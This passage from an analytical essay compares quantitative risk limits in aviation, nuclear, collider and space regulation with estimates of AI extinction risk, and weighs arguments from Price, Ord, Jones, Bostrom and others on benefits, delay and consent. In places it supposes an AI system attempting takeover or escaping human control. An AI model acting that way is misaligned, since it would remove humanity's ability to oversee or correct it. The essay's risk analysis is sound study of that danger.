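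Anyone who applies a risk limit compares a requirement with an estimate, in aviation as much as in AI, so that part of the objection is easy to answer. It is harder to tell whether Hubinger's estimate is enough like the ones engineers compare with their limits.

### The case against the comparison

Other people can check an engineer's estimate piece by piece, but they can't do this with a forecast in a social media post because it has no separate parts. Someone who doubts a fault tree, for example, can dispute the failure rate of a valve or point to a missing branch.

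Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, defines risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability, where hazard is the probability of a dangerous event, exposure is the value of what it threatens, and vulnerability is how susceptible that is to harm. For AI extinction the exposure is clear enough, but he finds the other two terms vague. If the fear is that someone will use AI to design a supervirus, the direct hazard is the virus, and AI researchers are not experts on whether a virus could kill everyone. If the fear is that AI will dominate humanity, whether it could do so depends partly on whether people could sabotage its supplies of energy and components, which is also outside AI researchers' field.

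This is a good reason to doubt that AI researchers can estimate the whole risk alone, but a weaker reason to leave AI out of the estimate. Dam engineers rely on specialists to estimate how often earthquakes happen, but they still count the deaths if an earthquake breaks a dam. Likewise, if AI made a deadly virus much easier to design, it would add to the risk even though the virus would be the direct cause of death.

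Other critics reject the forecast's premise. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport claims that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. If he is right, most of the risk that worries Hubinger disappears.

Homeland Security News Wire applies the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence to Dario Amodei's warning that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet. It accepts that such possibilities deserve serious investigation, but says experts have a particular duty to be careful because most people cannot assess the most advanced models for themselves. Amodei makes a similar complaint in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he criticises people who called for extreme actions in 2023 and 2024 without the evidence to justify them.

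These criticisms matter in practice because a regulator who tried to use Hubinger's 10% could not tell whether it was a careful estimate, or whether a new safeguard had reduced the probability to 5%.

### Who has to show what

The main reply is that in mature fields the operator has to show that an activity is safe. If a manufacturer told the FAA that nobody knew how often its new control system would fail, the FAA could refuse to certify the aircraft and would not need its own estimate of the failure rate to do so. On this view, the weakness of the 10% estimate is mainly a problem for the developers, because they have no better evidence that the risk is low.

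Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that where engineers treat the risks of aircraft or industrial plants quantitatively, the software should have numerical requirements too, and its makers should have to demonstrate rigorously that it meets them. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* accuses the AI safety field of borrowing the vocabulary of safety engineering to support claims that nobody can verify.

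The history that Homeland Security News Wire cites also supports the reply, because physicists ruled out atmospheric ignition before the first nuclear test without waiting for proof that it would happen.

The decision therefore determines which claim needs extraordinary evidence. Someone who predicts extinction needs evidence for the prediction, while someone who asks for permission needs evidence that the risk is below the limit. Over ten years, HSE's individual limit would allow about a 0.1% chance of extinction. A sceptic might think there is only a 1% chance that Hubinger's 10% is right, and no risk if he is wrong. The sceptic's own estimate is then 1% of 10%, or 0.1%, which is at the limit. To get below it, the sceptic has to be more than 99% sure that Hubinger is wrong.

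However, the reply assumes that AI should be treated like a reactor or an airliner. Most new products, including most software, go on sale without anyone having to prove them safe, so treating superintelligence like a reactor requires a separate argument.

### Huw Price's argument

Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price, a philosopher who used to direct research on existential risk at Cambridge, was answering a *Nature* editorial that had urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday.

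Price takes his main examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many patients for suspected heart attacks that turn out to be something else, because missing a real one would do so much harm. A criminal court puts the burden of proof on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is such a serious mistake. In both cases, the burden of proof depends on which mistake would be worse. For AI, Price thinks the worse mistake would be to dismiss a real danger of extinction, so those who want to dismiss it need the stronger case.

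Suppose, for example, that a precaution costs £10 million and would certainly prevent a disaster. HSE values preventing one death at about £1.34 million, so if the disaster would kill 100 people, the precaution is justified only when the disaster's probability is above about 7.5%. If it would kill 8.2 billion, the probability only has to be above about one in a billion.

This calculation does not raise the probability of extinction. Homeland Security News Wire is right that severity is little evidence of probability, but that is consistent with Price's argument, in which severity only changes how sure people have to be before they ignore a danger.

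Price also answers the objection that engineers have objective probabilities and AI researchers do not. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers had warned that cold weather could damage the seals in its booster rockets, though they had no large statistical trials to rely on. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 launches, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put it at about 1 in 100. Two shuttles were eventually lost in 135 flights, a rate of about 1 in 68, which is far closer to the engineers' estimate than to the managers' target.

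That is good evidence that rough expert judgements can be worth acting on. But the engineers at Challenger's supplier were worried about parts they had designed, and nobody has designed a superintelligence. Price admits that expertise is less clear-cut for AI, with major figures on both sides.

Price takes a rough limit from commercial aviation, assuming 100,000 flights a day and about three serious accidents a year. That is about one accident per 10 million flights, which he treats as the highest acceptable risk from an AI that threatens the species. If building superintelligence counts as one flight, a 10% risk is a million times that limit. Price sensibly uses accidents from all causes instead of the one-in-a-billion figure, although a limit for one aircraft is still lenient when applied to everybody on Earth.

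### Where the argument could prove too much

Price's principle might block almost anything if a disaster only has to be large enough for the principle to apply. Someone could claim that a new vaccine, or a ban on AI, has a one-in-a-billion chance of ending the world, and nobody could prove otherwise. Philosophers call a version of this problem "Pascal's mugging", after an imaginary mugger who has no weapon but promises or threatens something so enormous that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify handing over the money.

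Price replies that people have to rely on the expertise of those who raise the concern. He adds that the problem hardly applies to AI, because the probabilities experts give are far from tiny. This seems right for anyone who gives those experts some weight. It will not persuade a critic who thinks the numbers are worthless, and the weaknesses of the surveys give that view some support.

In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) address the same objection to their own argument about tiny risks, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They reply that there is no plausible way for this to happen, and that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel out.

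This works well for pencils but less well for colliders, because physicists had described a mechanism for disaster, however speculative, and leaving the machine switched off carried no matching danger. It works even less well for AI, because many specialists consider some of the mechanisms plausible. But the risks could still cancel if stopping AI in one country left a more reckless country to build it, because stopping would then carry a risk of extinction too.

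Whether a risk is large enough to act on also depends on the action. Even a very small chance of extinction can justify a study, which takes few resources, but it may not justify stopping a technology, which may require large sacrifices. Price's principle therefore supports investigating a speculative danger much more readily than banning the activity, and most of the absurd conclusions no longer follow if the response must be in proportion to the evidence.

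### Software in aircraft

Aviation has no measured probability for software faults, although critics of the comparison sometimes imply that established industries have one for every danger. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the one-in-a-billion requirement excludes software faults, even though a fault in flight-control software could bring an aircraft down.

Software does not wear out like a pump, but any design error in it is there from the start and causes a failure whenever the wrong combination of inputs arrives. Engineers cannot look up how often this will happen. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the industry's guidance, which leaves out methods for predicting software reliability from development data because they gave no results "in which confidence can be placed".

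Manufacturers instead follow a standard called DO-178C, which prescribes how to develop and check the software. They assign each piece of software a level from A to E, according to how serious its failure would be. At level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, they must trace the code to written requirements, have much of the work checked independently, and test every condition that affects a decision in the program. This approach, called development assurance, gives the FAA evidence that the manufacturer took great care, but it doesn't produce a failure rate.

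That evidence has limits. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, warn that even an organisation with the best process can produce seriously flawed software. A good process also cannot correct a bad specification. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the software responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the aircraft's nose down, as its designers had specified.

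Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, look back on the dispute over this approach. They had summarized an earlier version of the standard as demanding a very low failure probability and then accepting an inadequate method because nobody could prove that the probability had been achieved. Some people called this summary a caricature. Others used the same argument to defend the standard, saying that if nobody can demonstrate a failure probability of one in a billion, regulators are right to certify software without that proof. Some respected engineers want better practices but no numbers, because they think such numbers encourage self-deception.

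Littlewood and Strigini still prefer probabilities, but they think evidence of good practice better supports a claim that software has no dangerous faults than a claim that it fails at some particular low rate. An AI developer might similarly claim to be 99% sure that its system would never attempt a takeover. If every attempt succeeded and killed everyone, the remaining 1% would be ten times the risk that HSE's individual limit allows over a decade.

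Aviation shows that regulators can permit a serious risk without a number for it, but not that AI developers have earned the same treatment. Engineers write flight software to a detailed specification, while a large AI model's behaviour emerges from training, so its developers can't trace each thing it does to code written to meet a requirement.

### Why testing cannot establish one in a billion

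Testing might seem to be the obvious way to replace forecasts with evidence. Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). If it has just done so, the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/T, or about 3/T

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 1,000 per hour. By the same formula, a manufacturer would need three billion flight-hours without a failure to confirm a rate of one in a billion per hour. The bound also holds only if the test resembles real use.

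In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculate how long engineers would have to wait to see one failure in an example system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission.

| Copies running at once | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
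| 10,000 | 114 years |

Such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten copies. Fixing bugs as they appear does not help enough either, because the bugs that remain are rarer and take longer to find. Butler and Finelli estimate that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs from one experimental program to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

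Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and they fail independently, at least two will fail together only about three times in ten billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli warn that if the true rate of joint failures were one in 10 million hours, engineers could test for a century and probably never see one.

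They conclude that engineers must either accept a looser requirement or give up measuring reliability by experiment, and find neither option appealing. Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result with a different argument. If someone starts with no relevant knowledge and sees a system run for T hours without failing, there is only an even chance that it will run for another T hours. Faster computers have since made much longer simulated tests possible, but Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that doubts about whether the test itself is trustworthy then become more important.

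For AI, the same arithmetic gives very weak reassurance. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and four years without an extinction would rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.75 a year. Showing that the rate is below HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year would take 30,000 years without an extinction, even if the technology never changed. Any such record would also be free of extinctions whatever the true rate, because nobody would survive one to record it.

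A developer's record of earlier models does not help much more. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if all we know about a method is that it has succeeded n times out of n, the chance that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight safe generations of AI, that is 9/10. The record alone therefore can't justify much more than 90% confidence that the ninth will be safe, and it justifies less if the new model is unlike the old ones. People do have other knowledge, so it doesn't follow that the ninth has a 10% chance of disaster.

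Testing is much better at revealing danger than at proving safety. A single serious failure in 1,000 hours would be strong evidence against a claimed failure probability of one in a billion.

### When the calculation may be wrong

Suppose that a developer eventually produces a detailed argument that its system has only a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. Ord and colleagues explain why nobody should simply adopt that number. Any such calculation gives the probability of disaster *if the argument behind it is sound*. If X is the disaster, A means that the argument is sound and ¬A that it is not, the full probability is:

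P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The second term is then 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

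A smaller calculated risk would not change this. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist spoke of a less than 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance that CERN's Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. With the same two values for error, the total risk would still be one in a million.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of error may even be too optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that the leading ones do. They divide the possible mistakes into three kinds:

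- The background theory may be wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating.
- The model may leave something out. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, designers overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7. The explosion reached 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.
- The arithmetic may be wrong. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

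Long arguments are especially likely to contain errors. CERN's argument from exploding stars had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far above the risk the argument was supposed to rule out.

The correction matters much less for large estimates. Ord and colleagues say it might change 10% to 10.001%. That assumes the argument for 10% is probably sound, which is generous for most AI forecasts. If Hubinger's reasoning had a 50% chance of being wrong, and the risk in that case were 1%, the total would be 5.5%. For estimates near 100%, doubt can only lower the number. Neither correction would bring these estimates close to a risk limit.

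Ord and colleagues accept that their argument might be mistaken. But even if there were a 90% chance that the report's figure of one in a billion could be taken at face value, the remaining 10% would raise the estimate to about one in 10 million.

If the developer's argument for a one-in-a-million risk has a 1% chance of being flawed, and a flaw would mean a 10% risk of extinction, the total risk is about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times the developer's figure. For errors to add no more than another one in a million, the chance of a flaw would have to be at most 1 in 100,000. It is hard to see how a young science could justify that much confidence in a single argument.

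Several independent arguments could do better than one. CERN's later study of black holes gave three. The black holes should decay almost at once. If they did not, they should be unable to shed their electric charge, and the Earth's survival would then be good evidence of safety. If both of those claims were wrong, the survival of dense stars would still rule out black holes that could destroy the Earth quickly. If an AI developer had three independent arguments, each with a 2% chance of being flawed, the chance that all three were flawed would be 8 in a million. If the risk of extinction were 10% when all three were flawed, errors in the arguments would add less than one in a million to the total risk.

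But this works only if the arguments fail independently, and Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs do not. Three arguments that all assume the AI behaves the same way in tests as in real use could fail together. Ord and colleagues recommend having one team assess the risk and another attack the assessment. They also suggest checking whether the same method correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents, which an AI developer could do long before anyone had to trust the developer's estimate of extinction risk.

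## Weighing benefits, alternatives and consent

A risk above the limit can still be worth taking. Britain's HSE allows this for "exceptional reasons", and the US Army Corps of Engineers may tolerate a dangerous dam because of its benefits to society. Defenders of AI development argue that superintelligence could cure diseases and make people far richer, or that a less careful rival would otherwise build it. Even if they are right, most of the people exposed to the risk have not agreed to it.

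### Starr's finding and its critics

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out how much risk people accept for a benefit. He assumed that society had found a reasonable balance by trial and error, so he looked for it in accident statistics. For each activity, he compared the chance of death per hour with the benefit in dollars per year.

Starr concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those imposed on them, such as electricity generation. *Facts and Fears* (2009) summarises his hypothesis as a demand for stricter standards for risks people have not chosen. Starr also found that accepted risk rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

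His two rules have opposite effects on the limit for AI. Almost everyone would face the risk of extinction involuntarily, which makes the limit 1,000 times stricter. But if superintelligence brought ten times the benefit of electricity, the cube rule would make the limit 1,000 times looser, cancelling the first change. The cube rule is based on a curve drawn through a handful of activities, which is weak evidence for such a large adjustment.

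The main weakness of Starr's method is that people may live with a risk they haven't accepted. He linked about four deaths a year to a large conventional power station, treated that figure as society's balance of harm and benefit, and used it to judge nuclear plants. But the public may not have known about those deaths, or may have had no other source of electricity.

Surveys offered another way to study such preferences, as Otway and Cohen noted in *Revealed Preferences* (1975), their comments on Starr. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and to say how safe each should be. Participants thought many of the existing risks were too high, which contradicts Starr's assumption. They would accept more risk from activities that were beneficial or voluntary, but they also cared whether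 a risk was familiar and controllable. Slovic and colleagues later suspected that people object to involuntary risks largely because such risks also tend to be unfair or catastrophic. Almost 40 years after the first survey, Americans still ranked the risks in nearly the same order, and dread influenced their answers even more.

Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, but that does not show that they accept a 10% chance of extinction. Although using a chatbot is voluntary, people who refuse would die in the same disaster.

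### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Economists can instead calculate how much risk a benefit would be worth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes the economy grow quickly but might kill everyone for as long as it runs. In his model, society should keep running it while:

δ × v(c) ≤ g

Here δ is the chance of extinction from another year of use, g is the growth in consumption from that year, and v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For an American, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and annual consumption is about $40,000, so v(c) is about 6.

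Suppose the AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% yearly chance of causing extinction. The cost is 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so society should use it. At a 2% yearly chance the cost is 12%, and society should never switch it on. Jones says he made up both probabilities to illustrate the trade-off.

As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more. At a 1% yearly risk, society should stop once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them when γ is 1 and a quarter as much when γ is 2.

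| γ | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

In a second model, society takes the whole risk, δ, at once. Society should go ahead if (1 − δ) × U(AI) exceeds U(no AI), where U is the total welfare of present and future people, with later welfare discounted. The highest risk worth taking is therefore 1 − U(no AI)/U(AI).

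With γ at 2 and Jones's other assumptions, welfare is 325 units without AI and 342 with AI that raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. Dividing 325 by 342 gives about 95%, so the highest acceptable risk is about 5%. Even infinite consumption would raise welfare only to 350, because the welfare that consumption can add is limited at this γ.

Longer lives have a much larger effect because that ceiling doesn't apply to them. If the AI also halved the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, welfare would rise to 458 and the acceptable risk to 29%.

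| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, a 10% risk, such as Evan Hubinger's estimate, is not worth taking for wealth alone but is worth taking for wealth and doubled lifespans. This assumes the longer lives are certain if the AI doesn't kill everyone. If they were only possible, the 10% risk would be worth taking when their chance was above about 17%. For wealth alone, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly finds very little tolerance for extinction risk when γ is above 1, however much AI speeds up growth.

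All of Jones's limits are far looser than HSE's limit for the public, which works out to roughly 0.1% over ten years, and HSE would not accept such a calculation as a reason to exceed its limit. In Jones's model, a 10% chance of extinction is equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's risk is the same. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, which would make the limits stricter. He also leaves out safety work that could lower the risk before anyone takes it. *'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to include safety progress during a pause. Its original table of the best pauses contained an error, and with the corrected code, a pause is worthwhile in some cases where the table had shown none.

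### Bostrom's case for moving soon

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work helped establish the study of extinction risk, gives life extension even more weight. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a medical revolution everyone now alive will die within several decades.

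He assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live for about another 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, with a chance x of killing everyone, therefore raises life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the cut-off would be 33%.

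But these cut-offs compare launching immediately with never launching. Bostrom also considers waiting while researchers make the system safer. In his basic model, people should wait until the risk falls to:

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the present death rate of 1/40 a year, m₁ is the later rate of 1/1,400, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% of its value each year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, and the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 19%. The table applies the formula to other rates of progress.

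| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch at a risk of | Wait from a 10% risk | Wait from a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | None | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 1.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.0 years | 1.7 years |

Very slow progress on safety favours an early launch, because people would die during the wait and the system would become only slightly safer. Bostrom expects progress to be fastest once researchers can study the finished system. He therefore suggests moving quickly to the point where superintelligence is possible, then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it.

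The result depends on how people value very long lives. Bostrom concedes that few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. He therefore gives later years somewhat less weight, but this would lower the simple 97% cut-off only to about 93%. He also admits that if other medical research were about to slow ageing dramatically, it might be better to wait 50 years. He gives no probability for such a breakthrough, although it would undermine much of the case for hurrying.

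### Replies that count future generations

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only people alive now. In a preface to the forum version, he says that he set aside the analysis that includes future generations, and that it would matter to any overall judgement.

Including future lives can reverse the result. At 170,000 deaths a day, a year's delay would lose at most about 62 million lives. On Adrian Kent's rough assumption of 10¹⁷ future lives, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by one in a billion, since that would save 100 million lives in expectation. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even very long delays to technology could be best if they made extinction less likely.

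In Jones's model, giving the future more weight can either raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI brings infinite consumption without lengthening lives, the extra weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% when γ is 2. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises it from 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too. Lower mortality also makes the model's population grow faster forever, and Jones counts the extra people as a benefit. In a simpler version with a fixed number of births, doubling lifespans still justifies a risk of up to 50%.

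In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues that Bostrom's calculation ignores what people want. He points out that many people care about future generations and would not accept even a 1% chance of extinction in exchange for living to 1,000. He objects to overriding those preferences for people's own supposed good.

Governments rarely give much weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, and they often neglect foreigners who are alive today. A defender of Bostrom could point this out, but it is a poor reason to leave future people out of a decision that could prevent them from existing. Bostrom's paper is more convincing as an argument against never building superintelligence than as an argument for hurrying, since waiting is often the best choice even in his model.

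Some people set a risk limit without a model. In 2023 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, described his "Faust parameter", the highest chance of existential catastrophe he would accept for humanity to learn the answers to its greatest questions. In *Should GPT exist?*, he says it might be as high as 2%, which is nearly 7,000 times Arthur Compton's supposed limit of three in a million. Some readers mistook this for an estimate of the risk. Aaronson corrects them in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, but separately estimates a chance of about 2% that the race to build generative AI will play a central part in human extinction. He thinks the race is at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favours continuing with extreme caution.

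### If someone else would build it anyway

A developer can also argue that the danger would exist without its project. Its marginal risk, the risk its actions add to what would otherwise exist, might then be small or even negative. Some developers' safety frameworks take marginal risk into account.

Suppose a careful company's AI system would have a 10% chance of causing extinction and a rival's would have a 20% chance. If the company joins the race, it is sure to finish first, and the rival will then give up. If the rival is certain to build its system when the company stays out, joining reduces the risk from 20% to 10%. But if the rival is only 40% likely to build it, staying out leaves a risk of 8%, and joining adds two percentage points. With these numbers, joining reduces the risk only if the rival is more than 50% likely to build its system when the company stays out.

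That likelihood may depend on the company's own actions. Aaronson's friends asked him whether OpenAI had endangered the world by working with Microsoft and provoking Google into a race. If so, OpenAI's marginal risk includes some of the danger from Google's systems. A company that counts only the direct risk from its own model will tend to underestimate how much risk it adds.

The argument also applies to individual researchers. A researcher whose safety plan halves the chance of takeover has a negative marginal risk, unless publishing the plan encourages a company to go ahead with a project it would otherwise have abandoned.

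However, every participant can make the same argument, even when the total risk is intolerable. Five companies might be racing to build a system that has a 20% chance of killing everyone, whichever finishes first. If one company withdraws, the other four continue and the risk is still 20%. Each company can therefore truthfully say that its own participation adds no risk, even though the risk would be zero if all five stopped.

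A regulator that assessed each company's marginal risk separately would approve all five projects. A limit on the whole activity would stop them, because the regulator would then be deciding whether anyone should build the system. A single company that cannot influence its rivals, however, may reasonably take part while supporting a law that would stop everyone. Its marginal risk is a reason to keep building until such a law exists, but does not justify opposing the law.

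Whether the companies could agree to stop is therefore crucial. A commenter on *On extinction risk over time and AI* observes that one laboratory has little power to pause AI worldwide unless it works with every other capable developer, and that many people end the discussion there because they think such cooperation is impossible. But the competitors do at least share a fear of extinction from AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) opens with a 2023 statement calling for that risk to be a global priority, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, among others.

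*On extinction risk over time and AI* accepts two possible reasons for taking a risk of extinction. One is that AI would reduce the risk from other threats, such as nuclear war, by more than it adds. The other is that refusing the risk would lead to something worse than extinction, such as a permanent global dictatorship by whichever country built AI first. According to Buck, Compton thought even Nazi rule was better than risking the end of humanity. Both reasons for taking the risk need evidence. Someone who believes that the rival's system would also escape human control cannot easily use the second, because the rival would not rule the world either.

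### The risk of delay

Stopping also has risks. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the danger of launching superintelligence with the other threats to humanity that build up during a delay. In this model, waiting is worthwhile as long as safety work improves the odds of a successful launch faster than the other threats reduce the odds of surviving until then.

Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction and everything else has a 0.1% chance each year. Waiting another year then makes sense if it lowers the AI risk by at least about 0.1 percentage points. This calculation favours a longer wait because it leaves out the ordinary deaths that matter so much to Bostrom. Even so, Binder was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity. He also warns that it is rational for selfish people who want to survive to accept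 larger risks, so safer technology might just encourage them to launch sooner.

The risk of extinction from other causes may be even lower than 0.1% a year. The commenter on *On extinction risk over time and AI* considers such causes extremely unlikely for the next few decades and therefore favours a long pause. Someone who expects AI-designed weapons or a major war during the pause would want a shorter one.

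A pause could also go wrong. Bostrom lists many ways, including these:

- Governments might exempt military projects, leaving the work to people with less public oversight.
- A country might secretly break an international agreement.
- Computing power could keep growing during the pause, so that progress would be sudden and more dangerous when it ended.
- A temporary ban could become permanent, or require a level of surveillance that leads to dictatorship.

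He thinks these problems are less likely if the leading developer uses its lead to pause and work on safety, because the pause ends when a rival catches up. But he estimates any current lead at a few months. A longer pause would therefore need governments, and probably an international agreement.

These are serious objections to badly designed pauses, but Bostrom does not estimate how likely the outcomes he warns of are. Someone who demands strong evidence for a 10% risk from AI should also demand it for the claim that a pause would lead to dictatorship.

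### Who can consent

The clearest examples of people accepting a large risk involve consent. NASA set a limit of 1 in 270 on the chance of losing the crew during an International Space Station mission of up to about seven months. This is 37 times HSE's yearly limit for a member of the public. An astronaut would have to fly about 28 such missions to face a total risk of 10%.

Astronauts are well-informed adults who compete for the job and can turn down a flight. Staff at AI companies also choose their work, but they cannot escape the risk by resigning. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic, is as exposed to superintelligence as he was when he worked there. No one else can escape the risk either, including people who have never heard of these companies.

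Bostrom's comparison with surgery has the same problem. A patient can choose a dangerous operation, but a surgeon may not operate on a whole town just because its residents would live longer on average. The residents would also disagree about whether to take the risk. On Bostrom's account, people who are old, sick or poor have more reason to want superintelligence soon than people who are young and comfortable. Jones likewise finds that poorer people should be more willing to gamble for higher living standards. Even if the gamble is good on average, many individuals could reasonably refuse it.

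Requiring everyone's agreement would give each person a veto, which even Häggström thinks may be too strict. He proposes that developers at least get informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population. Majority consent would be far more legitimate than a decision by a few executives, but it would still expose the minority to a risk they had rejected. National governments could decide on behalf of their citizens, as they do for dams and reactors, but no government can consent for people in other countries.

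Aaronson points out that consent can also be an argument against restricting AI. Nobody asked the public before introducing the printing press or electricity, and he questions what right anyone has to take AI away from people who want it. A ban on superintelligence could also lead to deaths among people who never agreed to it. These are good reasons to include the benefits in any vote. But in medicine, a patient's wish for an experimental treatment does not usually entitle a doctor to endanger other people.

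Future people cannot consent. Trustees could try to represent them, and might reasonably assume that people who will exist would want to inherit a world under human control. It is harder to say what trustees owe to people who will never exist if humanity dies out. The answer depends on whether preventing a future life is a loss, and consent cannot settle that.

### Nuclear deterrence and samples from Mars

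Society has long tolerated nuclear deterrence, although critics of AI companies sometimes say it would never accept a risk like that of AI takeover from any other activity. For decades a few governments have exposed most of the world to the danger of nuclear war, and hardly anyone at risk has had a direct say.

In 2008 the Stanford cryptographer Martin Hellman estimated the yearly probability that a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962 leads to full-scale nuclear war at between 2 in 10,000 and 5 in 1,000. He likened the danger to living among thousands of nuclear power plants. That comparison depends on how often a plant is assumed to have a large radioactive release. His range is 200 to 5,000 times the one-in-a-million yearly frequency that American regulators proposed for such releases in 1986, but only 2 to 50 times the actual yearly rate per reactor.

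Someone with an even chance of dying in that war would face a yearly risk 1 to 25 times HSE's limit for the public. The 77 years without nuclear war since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 4% a year. Hellman's estimate could therefore be right, although it depends heavily on judgement.

If Hellman's estimate of the risk from nuclear deterrence is roughly right, society does tolerate risks far above its usual limits. That refutes the critics' claim about how people behave, but it does not show that the limits are wrong. Fischhoff and Slovic's objection to Starr also applies, because most people live with deterrence without having accepted it. Hellman saw his result as a reason to make the world less dependent on nuclear weapons.

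There may still be an argument for keeping nuclear deterrence that does not apply to building superintelligence. The weapons already exist and, like an old dam, cannot be removed quickly. A country that gave them up alone might make an attack or a conventional war more likely. Even so, HSE's framework would require governments to keep reducing the danger, and having lived with it for a long time would not count as an exceptional reason to tolerate it. The example seems to be a stronger argument against complacency about deterrence than against limiting AI.

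Space agencies planning to bring samples back from Mars have set a much stricter standard, aiming for less than a one-in-a-million chance of releasing even one unsterilised Martian particle into the Earth's environment. Hubinger's 10%, measured as a total risk, is 100,000 times that limit. The true gap is wider, because his estimate is for extinction, whereas a released particle would probably be harmless.

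The public cannot refuse exposure to Martian microbes or to superintelligence, and nobody has observed either danger. Space agencies can be strict about bringing Martian rocks to Earth, however, because a delay would cause few deaths and the rocks will still be there in 50 years.

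## Using the comparison to set a limit for AI

Space agencies set a risk limit for Martian samples before bringing any back, but no regulator has yet set a numerical limit for the risk of AI takeover. Developers have written their own safety rules instead, and they rarely state in them how much risk they would accept.

### Who sets the limits elsewhere

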